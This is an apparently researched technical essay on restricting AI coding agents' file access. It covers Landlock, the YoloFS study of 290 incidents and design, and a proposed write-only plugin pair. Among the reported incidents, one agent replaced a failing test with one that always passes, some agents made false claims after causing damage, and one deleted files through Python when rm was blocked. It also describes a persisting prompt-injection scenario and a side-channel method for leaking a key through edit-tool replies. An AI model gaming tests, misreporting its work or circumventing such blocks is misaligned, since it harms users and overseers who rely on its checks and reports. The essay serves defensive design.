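A file server for one directory needs less access than the harness that starts it, and Landlock's layers can restrict it further. For example, the harness could run in a sandbox that permits reading and writing throughout `/srv/job`. On starting, the reading server would add a layer that permits only reads in `in`, and the writing server would add one that permits only writes in `out`. The servers must be separate processes, for the same reason that separate `fs_scope` declarations would need them.

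Only the outer layer would restrict a shell that the harness starts, so the shell could read `out/report.txt` even though neither server can. To make `out` write-only for the whole agent, the harness must either offer no shell or run the shell under rules that also deny reading `out`. Under those rules, the shell would need another directory for files that its programs write and then read.

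## YoloFS and 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

An agent that can't escape its jail can still delete or overwrite the files inside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that most of the harm was inside the project the agent was working on. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for settings that let an agent act without asking for approval. The paper, for the operating-systems conference SOSP, also presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

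### Gathering and labelling the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. They consist of 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 posts on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, and the most common are Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

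The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, meaning harm was confirmed, and 49 as exploits, meaning someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The researchers don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

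These are the main results for the 207 incidents and exploits. The totals vary because some reports lack details. The numbers come from the paper's April preprint, in which Zhong and colleagues give slightly different counts for a few categories.

| What the study recorded | Reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 207 | 44% writes, 39% deletions, 17% leaks |
| Place of the harm | 205 | 58% inside the project, 42% outside |
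| Agent's reaction | 152 | 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% apologised, 11% made false claims |
| Recovery | 180 | 31% easy, 29% with substantial effort, 40% partly or wholly impossible |

Public reports aren't a random sample, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mistake they could undo, and a popular product with a public issue tracker attracts more reports. Claude Code's 97 reports therefore aren't evidence that it is more dangerous than Codex. The sample probably undercounts silent leaks, since users can't report leaks they don't notice.

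### What a project-wide jail could have prevented

The 58% inside the project comes to about 119 reports. A jail that lets the agent read and write throughout the project would have allowed all of that harm, because every path involved could pass a correct containment check. In one case, the coding agent Cline replaced a whole `.env` file with a single variable, destroying the other credentials in it. In another, an agent's Git command destroyed a day's uncommitted work. In a third, Cursor replaced a failing test with one that always passes.

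A perfect jail could have prevented at most the other 42%, or about 86 reports. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, didn't escape the name, and deleted the user's home directory instead. Another wiped a whole drive because of a quoting mistake. A jail that covered the shell would have stopped both.

The real share is probably lower, because some tasks need files outside the project. Package managers, for example, write to global directories, so a user would have to widen the jail to install anything with them. One agent copied empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Copying before deleting suggests that the task was to move the files, in which case a jail wide enough for the task would have included them. The study's figure for harm outside the project also includes a 13% category for secrets, which may count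 leaks of `.env` files even though these usually sit inside the project.

A jail built only into the file tools would have prevented much less. In the preprint, Zhong and colleagues attribute 65% of all damage to shell commands. If that share was the same inside and outside the project, such a jail would have prevented about 15% of the damage (0.42 × 0.35).

Withholding write access from the agents would have prevented the 83% of reported cases that were writes or deletions, and withholding read access would have prevented the leaks. But a coding agent usually needs to read and write the same files.

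### Why the existing guardrails failed

The study assigns causes to all 290 reports, and one report can have several. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. A wrong action by the model was a cause in 130 reports and prompt injection in 21. Ordinary mistakes were therefore far more common than prompt injection in this sample, although users are less likely to notice a successful injection.

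In 77 reports, the rules on file tools didn't apply to the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with its file tool could read it with `cat`. In 52, a filter on the text of shell commands missed what a command did. For example, Codex blocked `rm` even in its full-access mode, but the agent deleted files through Python.

In 41 reports, the sandbox was too strict or too loose for the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. After enough of these prompts, users turned the sandbox off. Among the looser ones, Cursor's sandbox let commands read the whole disk, and an agent used `cat` to read a file containing the user's access token for npm, the JavaScript package registry.

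In 80 reports, users had approved everything in advance, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Tighter rules can make this worse by producing more prompts. One Cursor user turned off delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

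### How YoloFS holds back a write

YoloFS is a kernel filesystem that sits on top of the user's existing one and covers the whole disk. A hook in the harness runs each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as its root filesystem, so the shell, the compiler and any script they start all go through it. Zhong and colleagues built hooks for Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

The paper describes this arrangement for commands. A harness's own file tools may run in the harness's process, outside YoloFS. The preprint describes running the whole agent inside YoloFS to cover these tools too.

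Suppose the agent opens `/srv/job/src/app.py` to change it:

1. YoloFS copies the file into a separate store on the disk and gives the copy a number.
2. In memory, it maps the path to that copy.
3. It adds a line to a journal with the path, the copy's number and what the path led to before.
4. The agent's writes go to the copy, and so do its later reads of that path. The original doesn't change.

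This is called staging. YoloFS deletes a file by marking its path as absent, and renames one by changing the map and leaving the contents where they are. OverlayFS, the layered filesystem in the Linux kernel, would copy the whole file to rename it, which takes longer for larger files.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command changes a staged file, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. A command-line program reads the part of the journal between two markers and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.

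If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, which the researchers call travel. The program replays the relevant parts of the journal and gives the kernel the map as it was at the time of that snapshot. Travel adds its own marker and erases nothing, so the user can inspect what the agent undid, and the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake.

At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits them to the real disk, aborts the session or leaves them staged. The kernel rejects any attempt by the agent to commit.

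Existing undo features cover less than YoloFS does. Wang and Zheng (2026), who developed the rival filesystem BranchFS, note that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files miss changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`. Git can't recover uncommitted work. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, the filesystem treats Git commands as ordinary file operations, so a user can recover even if the agent damages the repository's history.

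### Why a read can't wait for the review

YoloFS can delay a write because a write only changes the state of the disk. It can show the agent the new state and keep the old one for everybody else until the user decides whether to accept the change.

Staging can't hold back a read, because the program needs the file's contents to continue. Once it has them, it can send them over the network or pass them to the model, and restoring the disk doesn't make the secret private again. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, staging turns the effect (*f*, write) into a write to a copy of *f* but leaves (*f*, read) unchanged.

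YoloFS also can't delay changes made outside the filesystem. If a command pushes code to a remote server or deletes rows from a remote database, aborting the session won't reverse that. Zhong and colleagues leave such effects to other systems.

YoloFS therefore has to decide on a read before it happens. The user sets a policy for each path:

| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | permits | permits |
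| `write-ask` | permits | asks the user |
| `read-only` | permits | refuses |
| `ask` | asks the user | asks the user |
| `deny` | refuses | refuses |

A file without its own rule inherits the rule of the nearest directory above it that has one. The user can allow a project but deny its `.env` file. Without that deny rule, the agent can read `.env` without a prompt, as it could in an ordinary jail.

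When a program tries to read a path under `ask`, the kernel pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer for this one access or add a rule for future ones. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the read. The researchers call this progressive permission, because the rules develop as the agent works. The user can loosen or tighten the rules, whereas Landlock can only tighten a running process's rules.

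None of the five policies is write-only. A user could get much the same effect under `ask` by approving every write to a directory and refusing every read, but that would bring back the constant prompts YoloFS is meant to avoid.

### A build with a malicious dependency

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that runs `cargo build`, Rust's build command, on a project with a malicious dependency. In this version of the example, the project is in `/srv/job` under `allow`, and the home directory is under `ask`. The dependency's build script tries to steal an SSH key and then alters the project's source code.

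A simplified journal for the session would look like this:

```
P start
G /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa   read, user-denied
C /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa   deny
S src/main.rs             copy 1, was the original file
S target/app              copy 2, was nothing
P first-build
T undo                    back to "start"
S Cargo.toml              copy 3, was the original file
P new-dependency
S target/app              copy 4, was nothing
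P second-build
```

`P` marks a snapshot, `S` a staged file and `T` a return to an earlier snapshot. `G` records an access that YoloFS refused or asked about, and `C` records a new rule.

The build starts without a prompt. When the script tries to open the key, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user a request to read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`. This is much easier to judge than a request to run `cargo build`. The user refuses and asks not to see the question again, which adds the rule. On the project's web page, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show a similar refusal that produces a rule for the whole `.ssh` directory.

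The script then overwrites `src/main.rs`, and the compiler builds the altered code into `target/app`. Both files are only staged. When the command finishes, the agent sees the changes and the refused read. A build shouldn't need an SSH key or rewrite the source, so the agent goes back to the first snapshot, replaces the dependency in `Cargo.toml` and builds again.

Finally, the user reviews two changes, a modified `Cargo.toml` and a new `target/app`, along with the refused read. Both files reach the real disk only if the user commits the changes instead of aborting.

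If the user had allowed the read, the script could have sent the key to an attacker before the command ended. The agent could still have restored `src/main.rs`, but the user would have needed a new key.

### Hidden side effects in 11 tasks

To test whether agents notice damage, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also does something destructive. For instance, a code formatter deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source. Three tasks use a script that the agent can read, five hide the damage behind Makefiles and further scripts, and three use compiled programs without source code. The projects are only 10 to 41 lines long.

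The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. With YoloFS, the agent saw a summary of file changes after each command but was not told to look for damage. It noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. After one lint command, which is supposed to check code for errors, the agent saw that two files were gone, judged this unusual for a linting tool, and undid the change.

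In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source to another directory and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installer reset `config.json` and `.env` to default values, and the agent judged the result safe. A tool for repairing configuration files reset them in the same way.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one, after decompiling the program. Copilot had the same totals. Gemini failed nine tasks and didn't manage to run the command in the other two. The sandbox blocked Codex in all 11 tasks. Codex then asked to run the command outside the sandbox but couldn't tell the user what the command would do.

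YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* credits the system with catching the damage in all 11 tasks. This is generous, because in three of them the agent had approved the damage and only a careful user could have rejected it. No people took part in the test, so it is unknown how many would have rejected the damage.

Eleven tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, and a deleted file is easy to spot in a project with only a few files. The tests used models from around the start of 2026, and newer models may notice more, with or without YoloFS. All 11 tasks damage files, and none involves an attempt to read a secret. The researchers didn't recreate the incidents from their study, so the results don't show what share of those incidents YoloFS would have prevented.

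### Prompts on routine work

A separate test measured how often each system interrupts the user. Each of its 112 tasks is a single operation, such as reading, moving or searching for a file, on paths inside the project, outside it or through a symlink.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
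| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission prompts without reducing its success rate. It produced no prompts for access inside the project and about one per task for access outside it. Codex needed equally few prompts, but it often ran a command twice, first inside its sandbox and then outside it.

The comparison may be somewhat biased toward YoloFS. Because the harnesses have different file tools, the researchers told every agent to use shell commands, and Claude Code asks about most of those. In ordinary use, Claude Code would also read files with its own tools and might ask less often.

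An automatic driver answered the prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" wherever it could. This makes the counts comparable but leaves out the user's decision, which YoloFS relies on to protect secrets. A person who sees a clear request to read an SSH key is probably more likely to refuse than one who sees a long shell command, but the study doesn't test this. "Don't ask again" seems safer for a path than for a command. When Codex asked for approval to make a simple text replacement, one option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would let that program edit any file.

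### Speed, and what staging leaves open

Reading and writing a 1 GB staged file on YoloFS took within 2% of the time it took on ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath. The file was already in the staging area when the test began, so the result excludes the time YoloFS needs to copy a large file when the agent first opens it for writing.

Snapshots didn't slow down ordinary operations in YoloFS. OverlayFS couldn't support more than about 50 snapshots. In a longer test of repeated edits and builds, based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit the changes at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

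That final commit contained more than 100,000 files, too many for a user to check by hand. A user who stops reading the list is back to approving everything. Most of the files in a build are compiler output, so the review would have to separate that output from the source code to be of much use.

Hard links are probably a gap too, since the rules apply to paths. It's unclear from the paper whether a denied file stays protected when the agent renames a directory above it. Anyone who relies on a `deny` rule inside a writable project should test both cases.

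The user can also lose work at the commit. As the paper describes it, a commit replaces the original with the agent's copy, apparently without checking whether the user has edited the original in the meantime. Comparing content hashes at commit time, as Pydantic's plugin does for single writes, would detect those edits.

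## A read-only plugin and a write-only plugin, designed together

Landlock, Node.js and Deep Agents can each make a directory write-only, but none of them controls what a writing tool returns to the agent. The tool's replies can reveal a good deal about files the agent isn't supposed to see.

The pair of plugins below limits the replies too. It is designed for one job, in which an agent reads reports in `/srv/job/in` and writes a summary to `/srv/job/out`. This new design reuses parts of the systems described earlier, but no published plugin seems to combine them this way, so the combination is untested. Each plugin is an MCP server in its own process, so Landlock can give the two plugins different rights.

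### Reading from `in`

The reading plugin has two tools:

```
IN   = open("/srv/job/in", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY)      # once, at startup
SAFE = BENEATH + NO_SYMLINKS + NO_XDEV                # openat2 flags

list_reports(dir = "."):
    d = openat2(IN, dir, O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY, SAFE)
    if that fails: return error "not found" or "refused"
    return the name and type of each regular file and directory in d

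read_report(path, first_line = 1, count = 500):
    f = openat2(IN, path, O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK, SAFE)
    if that fails: return error "not found" or "refused"
    if f is not a regular file, or has more than one hard link:
        return error "refused"
    return up to count lines of f, starting at first_line
```

`NO_SYMLINKS` also blocks magic links. According to the Linux manual page, rejecting every symlink or mount can break systems that used to work, and programs should make both flags configurable unless they serve a security purpose. Both flags serve a security purpose here, and a folder of reports rarely needs links. `O_NONBLOCK` stops a named pipe from stalling the tool.

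The plugin returns "not found" for a missing file and "refused" when the kernel reports a symbolic link (`ELOOP`) or an attempt to leave `in` or cross a mount (`EXDEV`). Having separate errors lets a model correct a mistyped report name. It doesn't reveal which files exist outside `in`, because the lookup stops at the first step outside that directory. A request for `../keys/token` gets the same refusal whether or not the file exists.

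### What write-only has to mean

In this notation, a write-only plugin has effects only in T × {write}. This limits what the plugin does to files but not what it returns. If a tool fails to create a file and returns "file exists", it hasn't read any file's contents, but the agent has learned that the directory contains a file with that name.

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, defines a program as observing information when it tests the information and the result affects the program's later state. Under this definition, a call counts as a read if it produces an error message that changes what the model does next.

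A strict definition therefore has to cover replies. Let R be the reply to a call of tool *t* with arguments *a*, after the calls *h* that the agent has already made in this run. For any two states of the disk, *d* and *d′*, a write-only plugin must satisfy

R(t, a, h, d) = R(t, a, h, d′)

The write-only plugin's replies may depend on what the agent has sent, but not on what is on the disk. It therefore can't return file contents, listings, sizes or timestamps, or any error that depends on them. Landlock's write-only rules don't meet this definition by themselves, since a process can still look up a file's size.

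### Replies that reveal what is on the disk

Suppose the writing plugin had the usual tools, `write_file(name, text)` and `edit_file(name, old, new)`, and `out` held files from earlier runs.

An agent that tries to create `redundancies-2026.md` and gets "file exists" learns that the company has such a document. Returning "created" for new files and "replaced" for existing ones reveals the same thing. Bell (1974) similarly says in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report on a security model for military computers, that a file's name can itself be secret, so the directory containing it needs protection from unauthorised readers.

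A search-and-replace edit is worse, because it can reveal a file's contents piece by piece. Suppose `out/access.md` contains the line `key: ` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits. The agent asks the tool to replace `key: 0` with `key: 0`, which changes nothing, then does the same with `key: 1`, and so on up to `key: f`. One of the 16 attempts succeeds and gives the first digit. The agent keeps that digit and guesses the next one the same way. It has the whole key after at most 16 × 32 = 512 calls, although the key has 16³² possible values.

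Hash checks, like the ones in Pydantic's plugin, let the agent test a guess about a file's entire contents. The agent submits the guess as the new text, along with the guess's hash. The write succeeds only if the file already contains exactly that text, so a correct guess leaves the file unchanged. This works on a file that contains only "approved" or "rejected", but not on a long document. If the error message includes the current hash, the agent can check thousands of guesses against it without another call.

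A quota message such as "3,120 bytes left" reveals how much everyone has stored in total, and a second message shows whether somebody has added a file in the meantime. Vaguer wording doesn't remove any of these leaks, because the agent can still learn from whether its request succeeds or fails.

### Saving to `out`

The writing plugin has one tool, and its only argument is the text:

```
OUT  = open("/srv/job/out", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY)     # once, at startup
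used = 0                                              # bytes sent in this run

save_summary(text):
    if used + size(text) > 1 MB:
        return error "over this run's limit"
    used = used + size(text)
    repeat:
        name = "summary-" + 32 random hex digits + ".md"
        f = openat(OUT, name, O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_EXCL, 0600)
    while the error is "file exists"
    if opening or writing failed: alert the operator
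    return "accepted"
```

Because the plugin picks the name, the agent can't check whether a particular file exists. With 32 random digits, names will practically never collide, and if they did, the loop would pick another name without reporting the collision. The reply also omits the name. If the plugin numbered its files and returned `summary-17.md`, the agent would learn how many files came before it.

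`O_EXCL` works like the `wx` flag in the reference server, so a bug in the code that picks file names can't overwrite an existing file or redirect the text elsewhere.

The size limit counts only what the agent has sent in this run. The agent could add that up itself, so it learns nothing new from the error for exceeding the limit.

The strict definition requires the write-only plugin to return "accepted" even when the disk is full. Similarly, Biba's report says that when one program calls another, the caller generally shouldn't learn whether the operation succeeded. The agent may therefore tell its user that a summary is safe when it is lost, so the alert has to reach a person through a log that the model can't read. On a personal machine, where free space is hardly a secret, returning "disk full" is probably better.

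Reply time can still vary with the state of the disk. The plugin could remove most of this variation by replying before it writes, but few agents could measure the variation anyway.

### Appending, overwriting, deleting and editing

An agent that spots a mistake in its summary still has the text in its context, so it can save a corrected copy. The person collecting the files can tell from the timestamps which is newer. Some jobs need additional file operations, and each one adds its own risk.

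Appending fits a write-only plugin best. In Bell's model, `write` access allows both reading and changing an object, and a separate `append` right allows only changing it. An append tool that accepts file names would reveal whether a file exists through its "no such file" error. Instead, `save_summary` could keep the file open and return a random token, and `append_summary(token, text)` would accept only tokens from the same run. Its replies would then depend only on the agent's own calls.

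If the agent can overwrite files by name, it can destroy the text of any file in `out`, even if a uniform reply tells it nothing. With tokens, it can overwrite only its own files from this run, but an injected prompt could still cause it to erase the evidence of what the prompt made it write.

Deleting has the same drawback, and a delete tool that reports when a file is missing also reveals which names exist. An agent whose job is to leave a summary has little need for a delete tool.

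A write-only plugin shouldn't include an editing tool. The agent has to know the current text to decide what to change, the tool has to read the file to find the passage, and the result reveals whether the file contained that passage. A tool could replace the bytes at a given position without reading them, but the agent wouldn't know what it was replacing. If a job requires editing, it's better to do it in a third directory where the agent can both read and write.

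### Drop directories on Unix

Unix administrators had a similar problem in the 1990s with anonymous FTP servers, which let strangers fetch files without an account. Some servers also had an `incoming` directory where strangers could leave files. Boston University's instructions for administrators recommend making root the directory's owner and setting its mode to 733. The two 3s let everyone else enter the directory and create files there, but not list its contents. The anonymous account shouldn't be able to read the uploaded files.

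This is as close to write-only as ordinary Unix permissions come, but it has gaps. *Re: Anonymous FTP permissions* (1996), a message to a NetBSD mailing list, reports that visitors could create subdirectories inside the drop directory, and that these were readable as well as writable. One group used this to share files until it had filled the writer's 120-megabyte disk. An earlier message quoted there notes that mode 733 also allows deletion, because on Unix that right comes with write access to the directory. `save_summary` allows neither, since it creates only regular files and never deletes any.

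The CERT Coordination Center, which advised sites on computer security, suggested in its *Anonymous FTP Configuration Guidelines* a maze of protected directories for servers whose software the site couldn't change. Visitors can enter the top directory but not view its contents, so they need to already know the next directory's name, which works like a password. CERT warned that this couldn't guarantee protection from unwanted use. The append token is also a secret string, but it works only inside one run and the agent can't use it to read.

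The mail server Postfix originally had local users submit mail by placing files in a directory that anyone could write to. Postfix's security overview explains that a user could hard-link someone else's file into that directory and try to have it delivered as mail. Postfix then took away users' right to create files there and gave it to a small helper program, `postdrop`. Venema (1998), in *Re: Postfix design directions*, accepted this reluctantly and noted that the helper needed its extra right only to create the queue file, and to delete it if a signal interrupted the process. The writing plugin has much the same role, as long as the agent has no other way to reach `out`.

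### Keeping the two roots apart

Let T_in be every file the reading plugin can reach and T_out every file in the writing plugin's directory. The pair works only while

T_in ∩ T_out = ∅

The simplest overlap is nesting, where one root directory lies inside the other. A symlink, a hard link or a bind mount can also make one file reachable from both roots.

Putting `in` and `out` on separate filesystems deals with all of these. The flags in `SAFE` keep the reader on the mount that contains `in`, and `save_summary` creates files only in `out`. A hard link can't connect two filesystems, so no file belongs to both sets. The separation also keeps a runaway agent from filling the disk that holds the inputs, which is why the NetBSD message recommends a separate partition for `incoming`.

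A small launcher can open both roots and compare their device numbers, which identify the filesystems. If the numbers match, it exits without starting the servers. Otherwise, it passes each server only the handle for its own root. The check can miss shared files, because a network share mounted twice can have two device numbers.

The pair also fails if another tool can move data between the two roots. A shell can copy from `out` to `in`, and so can a nightly job that files old summaries with the reports. With the Git server, a call that returned nothing secret could put a file's contents where a later call could read them. An owner therefore has to check every tool in the harness and every scheduled job that touches these directories.

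### An overlap that lets an injected prompt return

Suppose both directories are on one filesystem, and the servers start without the launcher's check. The owner wants the agent to follow a template, `/srv/job/template.md`, and changes the reader's root directory from `/srv/job/in` to `/srv/job`. The agent can now read `out` as well:

```
Monday      in/supplier.txt contains a hidden instruction to add
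            a certain note to every summary
            the agent saves a summary with the note in it
Tuesday     the owner finds supplier.txt and deletes it
Wednesday   a new run lists /srv/job and opens Monday's summary
            to copy its style
            the note tells the model to add it again, and to leave
            one supplier's complaints out
```

The reader opened only files under `/srv/job`, and the writer only created files in `out`, as their rules required. But the attacker's text still exists after the file it came from is gone, and it will persist through every later run that reads an old summary.

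FTP sites had this problem between strangers rather than between agent runs. *Anonymous FTP Abuses* warns that if the writable area is also readable, anyone who can connect can copy what others leave there.

Copying the template into `in` would have given the agent what it needed without changing either root. If `out` had been on its own filesystem, the wider root would still have been a mistake, but `NO_XDEV` would have stopped the reader from entering `out`.

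### What the pair guarantees, and what still gets through

If the conditions hold, the agent can't alter its inputs through these plugins or read summaries from earlier runs. For example, a prompt injected on Monday can spoil Monday's summary but can't change the reports for Wednesday's run.

The pair doesn't stop the agent from copying a secret out of a report and into its summary. The security model that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to develop addresses exactly this. Every program and every object has a security level. A program may read an object only at or below its own level, and may write to an object only at or above it. For this job, that means

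secrecy(in) ≤ secrecy(agent) ≤ secrecy(out)

Bell explains the reason for the rule on writing, called the *-property. A program that can read a secret object and write to a less secret one might copy information from the first to the second. The second object's recorded level would then be wrong, and the system would no longer control who sees the secret. The system therefore has to forbid this combination of rights, whether or not any copying happens.

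Anyone who can open `out` should already have permission to read everything in `in`. If the reports include salaries, publishing the summaries to the whole company breaks the rule, even if the prompt tells the agent to leave the salaries out. Bell exempts a program from the *-property only after somebody has shown that it won't mix security levels. Nobody can currently show that for a language model that reads other people's text.

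The agent may also follow an instruction in a report. Biba's report turns the levels around to deal with trust instead of secrecy. Under its strict integrity policy, a program may read only objects at least as trustworthy as itself, and may change only objects that are no more trustworthy than itself:

integrity(out) ≤ integrity(agent) ≤ integrity(in)

The same inequality applies at every step, so information cannot reach a file with a higher integrity level than the one it started in, no matter how many programs it passes through. A summary of ten reports should therefore rank no higher than the least trustworthy of them.

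The plugins don't enforce this. The pair is closer to what Biba's report calls the ring policy, which restricts what a program may change but lets it read anything and makes it responsible for checking what it reads, which is a lot to expect of a model. Biba's low-water-mark policy seems more useful for agents. Under it, a program starts at a high integrity level, which drops to that of the least trustworthy object it has read. A harness could do something similar by withdrawing sensitive tools once the agent opens a report from outside. Under this policy, a program can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by starting again. For an agent, that means a new run with an empty context, which is a fairly minor drawback.

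Finally, another program may later run what the agent wrote. According to *Writable FTP home directory*, intruders could upload a file called `.rhosts` or `.forward` to an FTP server and gain access, because other programs on the machine acted on files with those names. `save_summary` prevents this by choosing the filename itself. It can't help if a script executes every file in `out`, or if a second agent reads the summaries and has a shell. Those programs need their own protections. Postfix's programs, for example, don't trust the contents of queue files, and those files can't mark a message for delivery to a command.

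Some newer systems track the flow between tools directly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which labels each agent, tool and database, records which calls led to which, and applies fixed rules that allow a call, block it or ask the user. Ji, Wu and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in the benchmarks they used, but they were testing their own system and assumed that the tools themselves were trustworthy. A rule could make `save_summary` ask for approval after the agent has used a tool labelled confidential. But this job always reads before it writes, so a rule that blocked every such sequence would block the job, and if the rule always asked for approval, the user would soon give it out of habit.

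### Tests for the pair

An implementer can run all but the last of these tests by sending requests straight to the two servers, so the results don't depend on a model. The tests need a fake secret in `/srv/keys/token`, like the planted credentials in the study by Huang and colleagues. The first test checks that ordinary work succeeds.

| | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `q3.txt` from `in`, then save a short summary | the text comes back, and one new file appears in `out` |
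| 2 | Read `../keys/token`, then `../keys/missing` | the same refusal for both |
| 3 | Read the token through a symlink in `in`, and list the link's path with a slash at the end | refused both times |
| 4 | With `in` and `/srv/keys` on one filesystem, read a hard link to the token | refused |
| 5 | Bind-mount `out` at `in/old`, then list `old` | refused |
| 6 | Make 100,000 reads of `a/token` while another process keeps swapping the directory `in/a` with a symlink to `/srv/keys` | the secret never comes back |
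| 7 | Call `save_summary` on the reading server, `read_report` on the writing server, and `write_file` on both | "unknown tool" each time, and no change on disk |
| 8 | Compare contents, permissions and modification times in `in` before and after 1,000 varied calls to the reading server | no difference |
| 9 | Save the same text with `out` empty, then in a new run with 10,000 files in it | identical replies |
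| 10 | Fix the random numbers so that the first name chosen already belongs to a file, then to a symlink | the file and the link stay as they were, and the summary gets another name |
| 11 | Fill the filesystem that holds `out`, then save | "accepted" for the agent, an alert for the operator |
| 12 | Start the pair with both roots on one filesystem | the launcher refuses to start |
| 13 | Put a marker in a report with an instruction to copy it, then run the real model | the marker may appear in `out`, because the plugins don't prevent this |
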